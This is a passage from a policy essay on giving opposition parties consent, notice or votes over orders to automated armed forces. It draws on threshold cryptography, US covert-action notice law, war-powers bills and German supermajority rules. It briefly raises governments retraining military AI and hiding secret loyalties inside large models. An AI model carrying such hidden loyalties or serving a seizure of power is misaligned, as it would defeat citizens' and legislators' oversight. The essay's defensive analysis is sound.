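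A government could get round a limit on large deployments by sending ten machines at a time. Porechna's design allows the required threshold to rise with the size of a transaction and can limit the running total across many transactions. A military version could count the armed machines already in the capital and require the opposition's consent for any more that would take the total above a fixed number.

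Changes to the keys or to the instructions of AI systems matter most, because they can undo every other protection. A government that could replace the public key in its weapons, or retrain the AI that recognises a domestic deployment, would not need consent again. Porechna requires approval to replace a member or renew the shares, and changes to the keys or AI instructions would have to require it too.

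But armed forces update software constantly, sometimes to close a security hole that an enemy is already exploiting. An opposition leader could not judge these updates without a staff of cleared engineers, and even they might not find a loyalty hidden inside a large AI model. Designers could reduce the burden by putting the consent check in a small, separate program that most updates would not touch. The opposition's engineers could study that program closely, but they would still need to review changes to the AI's objectives.

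Self-defence needs an exemption, since a ship cannot wait for a politician's approval while a missile approaches. The War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on when a president may send forces into combat, covers an emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces. That wording would be too broad here, because a protester who threw a brick at a military robot outside parliament might count as attacking the armed forces. A narrower exemption would be limited to specific actions, so that a weapon could shoot down an incoming missile or return fire from where it stands, but could not advance into a new district.

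Nuclear retaliation allows a little more time than missile defence. Gronlund and colleagues estimate that officials would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles on warning of a Russian attack. They believe three people could still take part in the decision. However, an opposition leader would hardly have time to question the evidence.

### Starting an action and halting one

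If the opposition leader is asleep, in prison or cut off from the network, an order does not go out under a rule that requires the leader's consent, but it continues under a rule that only lets the leader halt it. A government planning to seize power would therefore have good reason to cut the leader's telephone line under a halt rule, but would gain nothing by doing so under a consent rule with no fallback. A foreign invader would have the opposite incentives, because cutting the line under that consent rule would block orders to defend the country.

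It can also be hard to confirm that a halt command has worked. Simmons, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, discusses minefields that a country must switch off by remote command before its own convoy passes through. The operators need to know that the mines are off, but a mine that reports its status may reveal its position to the enemy. An opposition leader who sent a halt command would likewise need reliable confirmation that the machines had stopped, and some of them might be out of radio contact.

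The command would also have to leave the forces in a safe condition. If it disabled every weapon, a foreign power that stole the opposition's key could disarm the country before an attack. If it sent domestic units back to their bases but left air defences running, a foreign power would have less reason to steal the key.

Temporary consent combines parts of both designs. Simmons describes missile-enabling codes that could change automatically every day, so that an old authorization stops working. Similarly, a government might be allowed to move armed units into a city on its own authority for 24 hours, after which the units would have to withdraw unless the opposition agreed to an extension. This would help in a riot or a terrorist attack, but would be a serious weakness during a coup, when 24 hours may be long enough to arrest the opposition.

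### Holders who are lost, absent or dead

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its own election because decrypting the result required keys from all three trustees, and one had lost his key (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association decided to hold the election again with a threshold of two out of three, which protects against one lost key but also allows any two trustees to decrypt the votes without the third.

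The opposition could use alternates for its half of a two-party scheme. Suppose its leader, the leader's deputy and a senior colleague each held a share, with the same invented probabilities and independence as before. If any one of them could consent, an unlawful order would pass with probability 0.271 and a needed order with probability 0.999. If two had to consent, those probabilities would be 0.028 and 0.972. Requiring two of the three is therefore better on both counts than relying on the leader alone, who would pass an unlawful order with probability 0.1 and a needed one with probability 0.9. It also works when one of the three is ill. The advantage disappears if the other two always follow the leader.

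The opposition should choose the alternates. Otherwise, a government could arrange for the leader to be unreachable and take its request to a more obliging deputy.

Gronlund and colleagues intended their fallback to sole presidential authority for a surprise Russian attack that killed much of the government. They expected officials to set up secure communications during a period of tension, before any attack, so the fallback would rarely apply.

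That fallback suits nuclear retaliation much better than domestic deployment. The people who declare the opposition leader unreachable would work for the executive, which could also make the leader unreachable by jamming a telephone or detaining them. A government would therefore have a reason to use the fallback whenever it expected the leader to refuse. Officials with no such motive might also come to prefer it because it was quicker, and after a few years its use would seem normal.

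The fallback should depend on the type of order. If nobody can approve a domestic deployment, the machines can stay in their bases while police and human soldiers respond. For a foreign attack, the law could allow sole authority only for defensive action, for a few hours at most, and when sensors outside the government's control confirm the attack. It could also make each use public afterwards. These limits are not foolproof, but they would make using sole authority less convenient than asking for consent.

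The opposition could also give conditional consent before a crisis. Simmons gives the example of a missile battery with twelve officers who receive their shares in peacetime. The shares are useless, even if all twelve combine them, until a superior commander sends one more piece of information. After that, any two officers can launch. If the danger passes, the commander can cancel the delegation, and the codes change so that the old information no longer works.

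An opposition leader could hold the extra piece in a similar scheme. As tension with a foreign enemy rose, the leader could release it so that commanders could respond without further consent, then withdraw the permission later. An enemy would then gain less by killing the leader at the start of a war. The leader would still have to recognise the danger in time, and the permission would have to exclude operations at home.

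### When the holders change

An opposition leader who wins the presidency could hold both the old opposition share and the new presidential one. If the scheme requires any two of three shares, that president could then act alone.

Shamir showed how to replace the shares without changing the secret. In the earlier example, keeping the secret at 7 but changing the slope to 5 makes the three shares 1, 6 and 0. Combining an old share with a new one does not recover the secret. The president's old share of 10 and the secretary's new share of 6, for example, give 3 instead of 7.

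However, a former president and a former secretary who had both kept copies of their old shares could still combine them to recover the secret years later. Creating a new key after a change of government would be safer, even though every weapon would then need a new public key. Replacing the key must require consent from both sides, or a government could use the process to remove the opposition's share. It must also have a fixed deadline, or whoever lost the election could delay it.

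The weeks between an election and the transfer of power are the hardest to plan for, because the outgoing president still commands the forces and the opposition may be about to take office. The current opposition leader's share should remain valid until the transfer, and the new shares should be prepared but inactive. If a party's leadership is in dispute then, someone outside the government, such as a court or the speaker of parliament, would have to decide who receives its share.

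### What cryptography cannot do

A valid signature proves that enough shares were used to approve a particular order, but not that the order was lawful or honestly described. The signature should therefore cover the detailed instructions the machines will follow, and the holders need someone who can explain those instructions to them.

Sharing a decision can even make people less careful. In 2007, a US Air Force bomber flew nuclear missiles to Louisiana by mistake after several people in turn failed to check what it was carrying. Each could assume that somebody else had looked. An opposition leader might assume the military's lawyers had examined an order, while the lawyers assumed the leader would refuse it if anything was wrong.

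Cryptography also cannot distinguish willing consent from consent at gunpoint. A holder under threat might enter a false share to make the order fail. But some of the schemes that Simmons surveys detect a false share, and even identify who entered it, because ordinary users need to know about mistakes. A captor could learn from the same feature that the hostage had lied. Requiring consent from two opposition members in different places would make coercion harder, though a government in control of the security services might find both.

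The mathematical guarantee also holds only if fewer holders than the threshold are dishonest or compromised, and the signature protects only machines that check it. A ministry could install a different public key at the factory or build weapons without the check. Opposition inspectors would need access to factories, software and stored weapons to detect either. Police, private security companies and ordinary soldiers would remain outside the system, so a plotter who needed only a small loyal force could use them and leave the protected machines in their bases.

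## The case for informing opposition leaders without giving them a veto

A government could tell opposition leaders about a military order and listen to their objections without needing their consent. Knowing what the government is doing might help its rivals restrain it, without letting them stop the armed forces from acting in an emergency. The United States has used a version of this arrangement for secret operations abroad since 1980.

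### The Gang of Eight

*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, sets the rules for covert actions, which are attempts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the U.S. government's role. The president must approve a finding before the action begins, stating that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part, and it cannot authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute.

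Findings must be in writing. If there is no time to write one, someone must record the president's decision when he makes it and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. That deadline applies to the written finding, not to informing Congress.

Normally the president must report a finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before a covert action begins. He may tell only the Gang of Eight if he determines that limiting access is essential because of "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The eight are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and ranking minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give written reasons for the restriction and provide the other committee members with a general description of the finding.

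Within 180 days, the president must either give both full committees access to the finding or send the eight leaders a new statement of reasons for restricting it. Each new statement starts another 180-day period, and the law sets no limit on renewals.

Only the two committee chairs receive a signed copy of the finding. When the president's party controls both chambers, both chairs are members of that party, so the law does not entitle anyone in the opposition to a copy.

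The president can also tell nobody in advance, but must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Cumming 2010), an analysis for Congress's nonpartisan research service, describes a dispute over this phrase. Members of Congress took it to mean within a few days. President George H. W. Bush replied that he expected to meet that deadline but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer.

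The eight cannot stop an operation. Under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, an intelligence activity does not need the committees' approval to begin. Senator Howard Baker, a Republican, won that provision in 1980. The eight can object in private and urge the committees to cut off money. But the CIA can start an operation from a reserve fund that Congress refills only once a year, so a threat to the budget may take months to have any effect.

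Private objections sometimes work. Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee in 2009, said he had once complained to President George W. Bush and got a policy changed. But Hoekstra belonged to Bush's party, and a president may listen less to a rival.

### How the law developed

In April 1980, President Jimmy Carter sent a military mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees. The CIA's director briefed the committees after the mission failed. Cumming recounts that most members accepted the need for secrecy. But Birch Bayh, the Democratic chairman of the Senate committee, thought that not telling the committees showed distrust, and he suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group. Congress created the Gang of Eight later that year.

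The Iran-Contra affair exposed the law's weakness. Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to support rebels in Nicaragua. Reagan signed a finding on January 17, 1986, that authorized missile transfers to Iran. Several months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the CIA's director signed an agreement with the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee that promised them advance notice whenever an operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time. The committee's leaders did not know about the missiles, and Congress learned of the sales from press reports that November.

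In 1991, Congress rewrote the law to require written findings and bar those that authorize something already done. Reagan had signed a retroactive finding in December 1985 to cover an arms shipment from the month before. The negotiators' report added that presidents should limit notice to the eight members of Congress only for actions of extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life, but the statute omits the reference to risk to life.

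### Operations the law does not cover

Section 3093 would not require the president to tell anyone about armed robots on their way to surround Congress, because it covers only attempts to influence conditions abroad. It also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, but a government willing to break this rule would be very unlikely to report itself.

"Traditional military activities" are also exempt, although the statute does not define them. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) quotes a description from the 1991 negotiations. Under that description, the activity must be under a US military commander and related to current or expected hostilities, and the American role in the overall operation must be public or due to become public. In 2018 Congress added secret military operations in cyberspace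 to the category.

The limits of the exemption are unclear. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon was describing secret intelligence-gathering as preparation for military operations that might never happen, which kept those activities away from the committee.

Other laws require notice of some exempt operations, but usually afterwards. For example, the defense secretary must notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours of a raid to kill or capture a particular person, or of the use of a cyber weapon. Members of both parties sit on these committees, so the opposition finds out. An attack by autonomous drones under a US commander would probably come under similar rules, and the opposition might not hear of it until it was over.

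Presidents have often briefed only the Gang of Four (the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees) on sensitive intelligence programmes that are not covert actions. George W. Bush's administration did this at first with its surveillance and interrogation programmes after 2001. The practice is based on custom and leaves out the party leaders in both chambers.

### Reasons for stopping at notice

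Secrets are easier to keep when few people know them, and a leader who is only informed needs less information than one who must approve an order. A leader with a veto would want advice from lawyers, intelligence analysts and, for automated forces, engineers. But a leader without advisers may not understand the briefing. Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained in 2006 that members of the Gang of Eight could not take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports that the ban on telling colleagues seems to be a convention rather than a binding rule. If so, Congress could relax it without a new statute.

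Notice is also faster than consent because the government does not have to wait for an answer. If an opposition leader is ill or out of reach, the operation can go ahead without alternates or a fallback rule. Cumming notes that officials sometimes brief the eight individually by secure telephone. This saves time, but each leader may wrongly assume that the others raised no objection.

Another argument against a veto is that voters should know whom to blame. A president who decides alone must answer for the result, but if an opposition leader shared the decision, each could blame the other. Informing opposition leaders can also blur responsibility. The Senate committee behind the 1980 law hoped that consultation would "share the President's burden", and a leader who heard about an operation and kept quiet will find it awkward to condemn it later.

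Deterrence is the argument most relevant to a one-party seizure. A president who has to describe a plan to a rival can expect objections, a fight over money and perhaps an investigation. Some observers cited by Cumming believe an administration would think carefully before going ahead against the leaders' wishes. Having to inform them could discourage a foolish or embarrassing operation, but a president who intends to arrest the opposition's leaders has little reason to care about their disapproval.

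Such a president would worry more about the people opposition leaders might warn. The Gang of Eight receives secret briefings, but the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. An opposition leader could likewise reveal an illegal deployment and appeal to judges, the public and the soldiers involved. Automation weakens this threat, because disclosure would not cause machines to refuse orders.

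### Six options for reform

Cumming set out six changes that Congress could make if it found the existing arrangement inadequate:

- abolish the Gang of Eight procedure and let the intelligence committees write their own rules for restricted briefings;
- keep the procedure, but tell every committee member when the president is withholding details and describe the main features of the operation;
- let the chair and ranking member of each committee decide whether to grant a president's request for secrecy, with the president prevailing if they disagree;
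- limit the procedure to covert action, end the restriction when the operation is no longer sensitive, and let the eight take notes, consult one another formally and decide when to inform the committees;
- replace the Gang of Eight with the Gang of Four, whose members could then consult party leaders and staff;
- inform both full committees of every covert action.

None of these options includes a veto. They mostly concern how many people are informed and who decides that number. Replacing the eight with the four would weaken the opposition's safeguard, because the opposition's leader would find out only if a committee member chose to tell them.

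The House intelligence committee favoured the first option, but Barack Obama's administration threatened a veto. Congress adopted the Senate's milder approach in 2010. This introduced the 180-day review and required the president to give reasons in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, updated in 2013. The service could not establish how well presidents had complied with the law, or whether the eight had ever used their expected power to inform the full committees.

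### Committees for consultation before a war

Other proposals would require consultation as well as notice. In July 2008 the National War Powers Commission proposed a legal duty to consult Congress before significant wars, as Stanford FSI's *National War Powers Commission recommends War Powers Consultation Act of 2009* (2008) reported. Former secretaries of state James Baker, a Republican, and Warren Christopher, a Democrat, led the commission.

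Their plan would create a committee of 20 congressional leaders from both parties, with its own staff and access to intelligence. The president would have to consult it before sending troops into combat that he expected to last more than a week. If secrecy prevented this, he would have to consult it within three days after the combat began. At a 2009 Senate hearing, Christopher defined consultation as a timely exchange of views. Baker stressed that the president would not need the committee's approval, although both chambers would have to vote on the war within 30 days.

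Christopher thought presidents had sometimes consulted the people most likely to agree with them. A committee whose membership is fixed by law would prevent this, because the president could not leave out a hostile opposition leader.

Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and John McCain, a Republican, turned the plan into a Senate bill, the *War Powers Consultation Act of 2014*. Its committee would have consisted of the Speaker, the Senate majority leader, the two minority leaders, and the chair and ranking member of each chamber's committees on foreign affairs, armed services, intelligence and appropriations, giving each party ten seats.

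Before a significant conflict, the president would have had to discuss it with the committee and submit a classified written report on the reasons for fighting, the objectives, and the conflict's likely scale and length. He would then have had to consult the committee at least every two months and report each year on all such conflicts and most smaller operations.

Equal numbers of members would not have given the parties equal influence. The Speaker and the Senate majority leader would have alternated as chair and vice chair and appointed the staff together. If the president's party led both chambers, the opposition would have depended on staff hired by his allies, although the bill did require the staff to be bipartisan. According to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Role for Congress and the President in War* (2009), an earlier proposal from 1988 would have let each party's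 members choose some of the people in a similar group.

The exceptions drew more criticism. They included covert operations, rescue missions, actions to prevent an imminent attack and limited reprisals against states that sponsor terrorism. At the House hearing, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the committee's senior Republican, warned that the executive branch would find ingenious ways to use them. Howard Berman, the Democratic chairman, asked about an air strike on another country's nuclear facilities that might take less than a week but start a much longer war. Christopher answered that the law would apply once fighting passed seven days, by which time it would be too late for advice on whether to begin.

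Senator Russ Feingold feared that presidents would treat consulting the committee as a substitute for a vote by Congress. He also pointed out that he had been an early sceptic of the case for invading Iraq but would not have had a seat on it. Louis Fisher of the Library of Congress argued in *The Baker-Christopher War Powers Commission* that the plan would strengthen the president's ability to start wars and weaken control by Congress and the public.

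The 2014 bill also left a gap for automated forces. It applied to the deployment of "members of the Armed Forces", so a president might argue that machines directed from a base in Nevada did not count. Later that year, Lawfare's *Fence-Sitting and War Powers Reforms* noted that the bill had made no progress since its referral to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

In a December 2019 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn proposed that the executive branch give nuclear briefings at least once a year to the four party leaders in Congress and the chairs and ranking members of the armed services, foreign relations and intelligence committees. The briefings would cover the president's guidance on using nuclear weapons and the procedure for ordering a strike. A president considering a strike would consult at least the four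 party leaders when there was time.

Moniz and Nunn also wanted a permanent council of congressional leaders, because they thought trust could not be built in the middle of a crisis. Annual briefings on automated forces could likewise build trust before a crisis. An opposition leader who already knew what instructions the machines followed and which people could change them would have a better chance of understanding an urgent order. A president could start such briefings without a new law, but the next president could stop them.

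### Briefings in Britain and Israel

British governments brief opposition leaders by convention. The Leader of the Opposition normally belongs to the Privy Council, whose members formally advise the monarch and swear an oath of secrecy. Anyone briefed "on Privy Council terms" has promised to keep the information confidential. The prime minister decides whether to offer a briefing and how much to reveal. In January 2024, Rishi Sunak's government briefed Keir Starmer, then the Labour opposition leader, hours before British aircraft struck Houthi forces in Yemen.

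Israel's Knesset Law requires the prime minister to update the opposition leader on affairs of state at least once a month. If there are several opposition parties, the law gives the post to the leader of the largest one, unless most opposition members agree on someone else.

The Israeli rule makes it harder for a prime minister to keep a rival uninformed for a year, but a monthly meeting may come three weeks after an important order. A British briefing can come just before an operation, but only if the prime minister chooses to give one. A safeguard against a seizure of power would need both Israel's legal duty and Britain's timing, so that a domestic deployment automatically triggered a briefing.

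### Notice without time to think

About two hours before his television address on October 22, 1962, President John F. Kennedy told congressional leaders that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba and that he would announce a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. He and his advisers had already spent six days debating how to respond.

The leaders protested fiercely. Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright, both from Kennedy's own party, argued for an invasion. In a speech published by the Federation of American Scientists, Alton Frye said Kennedy later recognised that the leaders had had little chance to weigh the options. Kennedy believed that, given time and information, they would have reached the same conclusion as his advisers.

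That belief was convenient for Kennedy, and nobody can test it. But several of his advisers had also favoured an air strike at first and changed their minds during the week. The congressional leaders didn't have that week because Kennedy briefed them late, so he heard their first reactions and had almost no time to use any good advice. Giving them a veto that evening could have been worse, since leaders who wanted an invasion might have refused the blockade.

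Reagan gave congressional leaders slightly more time before the bombing of Libya in April 1986. Senator Richard Lugar told the 2009 Senate hearing that the aircraft were already in the air and about three hours from their targets when the discussion began. It lasted two and a half hours. Reagan could presumably still have recalled the aircraft, but a president is harder to dissuade once an attack is under way.

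An opposition leader who learned of a domestic deployment at such a late stage could do little more than protest. A useful rule would set a minimum delay between the notice and the movement of the machines, and would allow the leader to go to court or to the public during that time. Software could enforce the delay, for example by making the machines reject any domestic order that lacked proof it had been in a log open to the opposition leader for at least three hours. An independent body would have to issue this proof, because a leader who had to sign a receipt could block the order by refusing to sign.

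The opposition leader would still have no veto, but a judge might have time to suspend an unlawful order. In a real riot, people could die because of the delay if police and human soldiers could not cope without the machines. The delay would also fail as a safeguard if the government controlled the log or arrested the opposition leader before entering the order.

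## The case for a vote of the whole legislature

Reserved vetoes and consultation committees rely on a few senior politicians and leave out most elected members, such as Senator Feingold. Some reformers would instead let every member vote on the most serious military orders.

### The Markey-Lieu bill

The best-known American version concerns nuclear first use. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Ted Lieu of California, both Democrats, are the lead sponsors of the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025, which would bar federal spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike in the declaration. In a letter to President Biden, the two sponsors argued that only Congress may declare war and that no act of war is clearer than using nuclear weapons first (Office of Senator Markey, 2024).

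Congress has not declared war since the Second World War. It has authorized later wars by statute, and Mulligan concluded that such a statute would not satisfy the 2017 version of the bill. A declaration of war that didn't mention nuclear weapons would not satisfy it either.

The 2017 version left it to the president to determine whether an enemy had already launched a nuclear strike. The 2025 version requires the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to confirm the strike to him. A president could no longer fabricate a nuclear attack on his own, but he can dismiss both officials.

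The bill relies on officials obeying a law against spending money that Congress has not provided. It would not lock the weapons themselves, so a version for automated forces would also have to make the machines check for a vote.

The idea dates to at least 1972, when Senator William Fulbright proposed that, without a declaration of war, the president should need the explicit approval of Congress to use nuclear weapons first. The Senate rejected his amendment 68 to 10, partly because he had not first offered it in committee, according to *First Use by Only One Decision Maker* (Stone, 1984). Members introduced the first version of the present bill in September 2016.

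Council for Livable World's *Key National Security Legislation 2025-2026* dates the current Senate and House versions to January 22 and 23, 2025. None of the Senate version's seven original sponsors was a Republican. The House version, H.R. 669, was still in committee in mid-2026. The U.S. Senate's *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025) is Markey's draft of the restriction as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

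The war the United States began against Iran in February 2026 made the question more urgent. In April, President Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran gave in to his demands, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) called on Congress to intervene. In October, more than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026).

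Unless Congress passes the bill first, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins. Democrats will then control both chambers and could pass a new version, but Trump could veto it.

A rival bill would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that a first strike was valid and legal (Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez, *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War*, 2026). That requirement would keep the decision within the administration.

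### Voting to start a war and voting to stop one

Under the Markey-Lieu bill, the president could not act until Congress voted yes. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, in practice, the president often starts fighting first and Congress must then vote to stop him.

Opponents of the Iran war needed many attempts to win such a vote. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, counted seven failed resolutions in the Senate and two in the House, most defeated narrowly along party lines. On June 3 the House voted 215 to 208 to direct Trump to withdraw from the fighting. The Senate agreed on June 23, 50 to 48, according to *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* (2026). Republicans led both chambers, so the result depended on a few of them voting against their own president.

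Congress passed a resolution on the Iran war without sending it to President Trump for signature. It was the first time both chambers had used this procedure successfully, but Trump refused to comply. He declared a ceasefire over, reinstated a naval blockade and resumed bombing, as Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) recounts. Most lawyers think a 1983 Supreme Court decision prevents such a resolution from binding a president.

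A resolution with the force of law would have needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. If every member voted, 146 of the 435 representatives or 34 of the 100 senators could have kept the war going. If Trump had needed approval in advance, a majority against him in either chamber would have prevented the war, provided he obeyed the law.

The June majority did not last in the Senate, which rejected another Iran resolution in November, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* (2026). If a rule required prior approval, opponents would not have to rebuild their majority each time fighting resumed.

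### Whether a public vote is harder to capture

A president with a united party could have won over the Federation of American Scientists' committee by persuading one more member in private. Winning a vote in the House can require 218 members, and the public can see how each member voted. Anderson argues that the repeated Iran votes forced members to take public positions and, as the war became less popular, helped persuade some of them to oppose it.

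But a president needs to win over only a few members if the vote is close. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, told Trump that he would not change his vote against the war until he received a briefing. According to PBS's *Some House Republicans defect to again pass resolution*, the White House gave him a private meeting, and he changed his vote when the Senate voted again. He may have heard a good argument or yielded to pressure. The public cannot judge the meeting, but Louisiana's voters know that he switched and can ask him why, whereas a member of a secret committee might never have to explain such a change.

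Party discipline is a bigger problem, especially in a parliamentary system. In November 2001, German chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined a vote on sending troops to the American-led campaign against terrorism with a vote of confidence in his government. He won with 336 votes, two more than he needed. The opposition Christian Democrats supported the deployment but voted no because they did not want to keep Schröder in office, while some members of his coalition voted yes to save the government. The public vote therefore didn't show how many members thought the deployment was wise.

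Under a simple-majority rule, the opposition therefore gets a debate and a recorded vote, but it can block an order only if some of the government's own supporters join it. Such rebellions happen, as the Iran votes showed, but they are less likely over an order that would keep the rebels' own party in power.

### Speed and secrecy

Stone preferred a decision by the whole Congress to one by the president alone, even if Congress had no special rules for acting quickly or in secret. The usual objection is that a full legislature is too slow and too open for a crisis. Stone proposed his committee for people who accepted the need for a check but considered a vote of the full Congress impractical.

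Stone had evidence that there would be time for more than one person to decide on first use. He quoted Kenneth Rush, then deputy secretary of state, who told Congress in 1973 that American nuclear forces in Europe were not likely to be "overrun, destroyed or used within two days". Congress can act within two days. It declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and it authorized force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But those votes were nearly unanimous, and Congress would probably take longer to debate a proposal to use nuclear weapons first.

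Smaller operations often end before a legislature could meet. Just Security cites a review of nearly 40 presidential reports on hostilities meant to answer a threat, protect Americans or rescue hostages. In 30 of these cases, the operation ended within two days. A law requiring a vote would therefore need to exempt rescues as well as immediate self-defence.

A full vote is harder to keep secret. An enemy that watched Congress debate a nuclear strike could hide its missiles or fire them first. Stone thought that announcing his committee's approval might be a useful warning, like drawing a revolver from its holster, but he wanted the announcement to be optional. A public vote would give the warning even if the president didn't want to give it.

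Openness does much less harm when the order is to send armed machines into the country's own capital. A government trying to stop a riot loses little by announcing that it wants reinforcements. The greater danger is that the machines will close the roads before members can reach parliament, so the vote would have to take place before the machines leave their bases.

### How a supermajority gives the opposition a share

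If an order needs the votes of two-thirds of a legislature, any group with more than one-third can block it. A government with less than two-thirds must therefore win support from other parties, even though the law never mentions an opposition leader. This avoids a problem in the United States, where a minority leader can belong to the president's party. It also means no speaker or court has to decide which of several parties counts as the opposition.

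The US Senate's ordinary rules have a similar effect. Ending debate on most measures takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could normally hold up a declaration of war that authorized a nuclear strike. But this protection is weak because a determined majority could remove it by changing the Senate's rules.

A supermajority vote is a threshold rule in which hundreds of legislators each hold a share of the authority. For automated forces, someone would have to tell the machines how the legislature had voted. If the speaker certified the result, a plotter would need to control only the speaker, who normally belongs to the majority. Each member could instead hold a share of the signing key, so that the machines would accept an order only after two-thirds of the members had signed it. But a member whose signing device was lost or broken could not sign, which would have the same effect as a vote against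 the order.

### Germany's two-thirds votes

Germany's constitution requires supermajorities for two kinds of military emergency. Under Article 115a, the federal government can ask parliament to declare a state of defence when an armed attack on the country is under way or imminent. The declaration needs two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag, the elected chamber, including a majority of all its members. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, must also consent.

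A state of defence expands the federal government's powers. If the Bundestag's term runs out during the emergency, the Bundestag stays in office until six months after the emergency ends. A governing party that could declare an emergency alone could therefore postpone an election it expected to lose.

Article 80a covers a state of tension, a preparatory stage that brings emergency laws into force, including conscription. Declaring one also requires two-thirds of the votes cast. During either emergency, the armed forces may protect civilian property and direct traffic inside Germany as far as their defence mission requires. A simple majority can activate many of the emergency laws one at a time, so the government can bring those laws into force without a two-thirds vote.

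Ordinary deployments abroad need only a simple majority. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag must approve armed missions, normally in advance, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. A government with a united majority can win these votes without the opposition.

In the February 2025 election, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) won 208 of the Bundestag's 630 seats, Alternative for Germany (AfD) 152, the Social Democrats (SPD) 120, the Greens 85, the Left 64 and a party of the Danish minority one. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats formed a coalition with 328 seats, 12 more than the 316 needed for a majority of all members but 92 fewer than the 420 needed for two-thirds if everyone votes. In that case, 211 votes against would block a declaration.

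| Opposition parties voting against | Seats | Enough to block a two-thirds vote? |
|---|---|---|
| AfD alone | 152 | No |
| Greens and Left | 149 | No |
| AfD and Left | 216 | Yes |
| AfD and Greens | 237 | Yes |
| AfD, Greens and Left | 301 | Yes |

The coalition can reach two-thirds either with the AfD or with both the Greens and the Left. The Greens alone would bring it to 413 votes, seven short. The opposition can block a declaration only if the AfD joins with at least one other party. If the law instead gave a reserved share to the largest opposition party, the AfD's leader could block the order alone.

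Attendance matters because the threshold is two-thirds of votes cast. If the Left's 64 members stayed away, the threshold would fall to 378, and the coalition and the Greens could pass the declaration together. If a government kept 138 opposition members out of the chamber, its own 328 votes would be exactly two-thirds of the remaining 492. Requiring two-thirds of all members would remove this incentive to detain opponents. But a foreign attack that killed or scattered more than a third of the members would then make a declaration impossible.

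If Germany's Bundestag cannot meet in time in an emergency, a Joint Committee of 32 Bundestag members and 16 Bundesrat members can declare a state of defence, again by two-thirds. Dividing the 32 seats in proportion to party strength would give the AfD, the Greens and the Left about 15 between them. They would need 17 of the committee's 48 votes to block a declaration, so they might not have the veto there that they have together in the full chamber. If an armed attack has begun and the authorities cannot act at once, the declaration counts as already made under the constitution.

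The two-thirds rule also does not cover the order that would be most useful to a party trying to seize power. Article 87a lets the federal government use soldiers, without a prior vote, against organised and armed insurgents when the police cannot cope and the constitutional order is in danger. Either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat can demand that the deployment end. The government normally controls the Bundestag, so the opposition would have to rely on the Bundesrat, where its parties may have enough influence through state governments to make that demand.

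### When one party wins too many seats

Under a supermajority rule, a party's blocking power grows with its number of seats, so a small party cannot stop an order without allies. This makes the rule easier to defend than a reserved share of command, which gives an opposition leader with a fifth of the seats the same veto as one with almost half. A hostile majority would also find it harder to take away a party's vote than to deny it a reserved share. The other parties in the Bundestag have kept the AfD off the panel that oversees the intelligence services, but they cannot stop its members from voting in the chamber.

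The disadvantage of a two-thirds rule is that the opposition can lose its veto in a single election. After the 1964 American election, President Lyndon Johnson's Democrats held 295 of 435 seats in the House and 68 of 100 in the Senate. The rule would have let them approve any order without a Republican vote in 1965, the year Johnson sent the first combat units to Vietnam. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz and its ally won 133 of 199 seats in 2014, just enough for two-thirds, with about 45% of the national party-list vote. Fidesz had rewritten the electoral law during the previous term.

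A government can also exploit the time between an election and the new legislature's first meeting. In March 2025, Germany's Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens amended the constitution to allow more borrowing for defence and infrastructure. They passed the amendment in the outgoing Bundestag, a week before the new one met, because the AfD and the Left would have enough seats in the new one to block it. This was lawful, but a government planning to seize power could hurry a military authorization through in the same way before its opponents took their seats.

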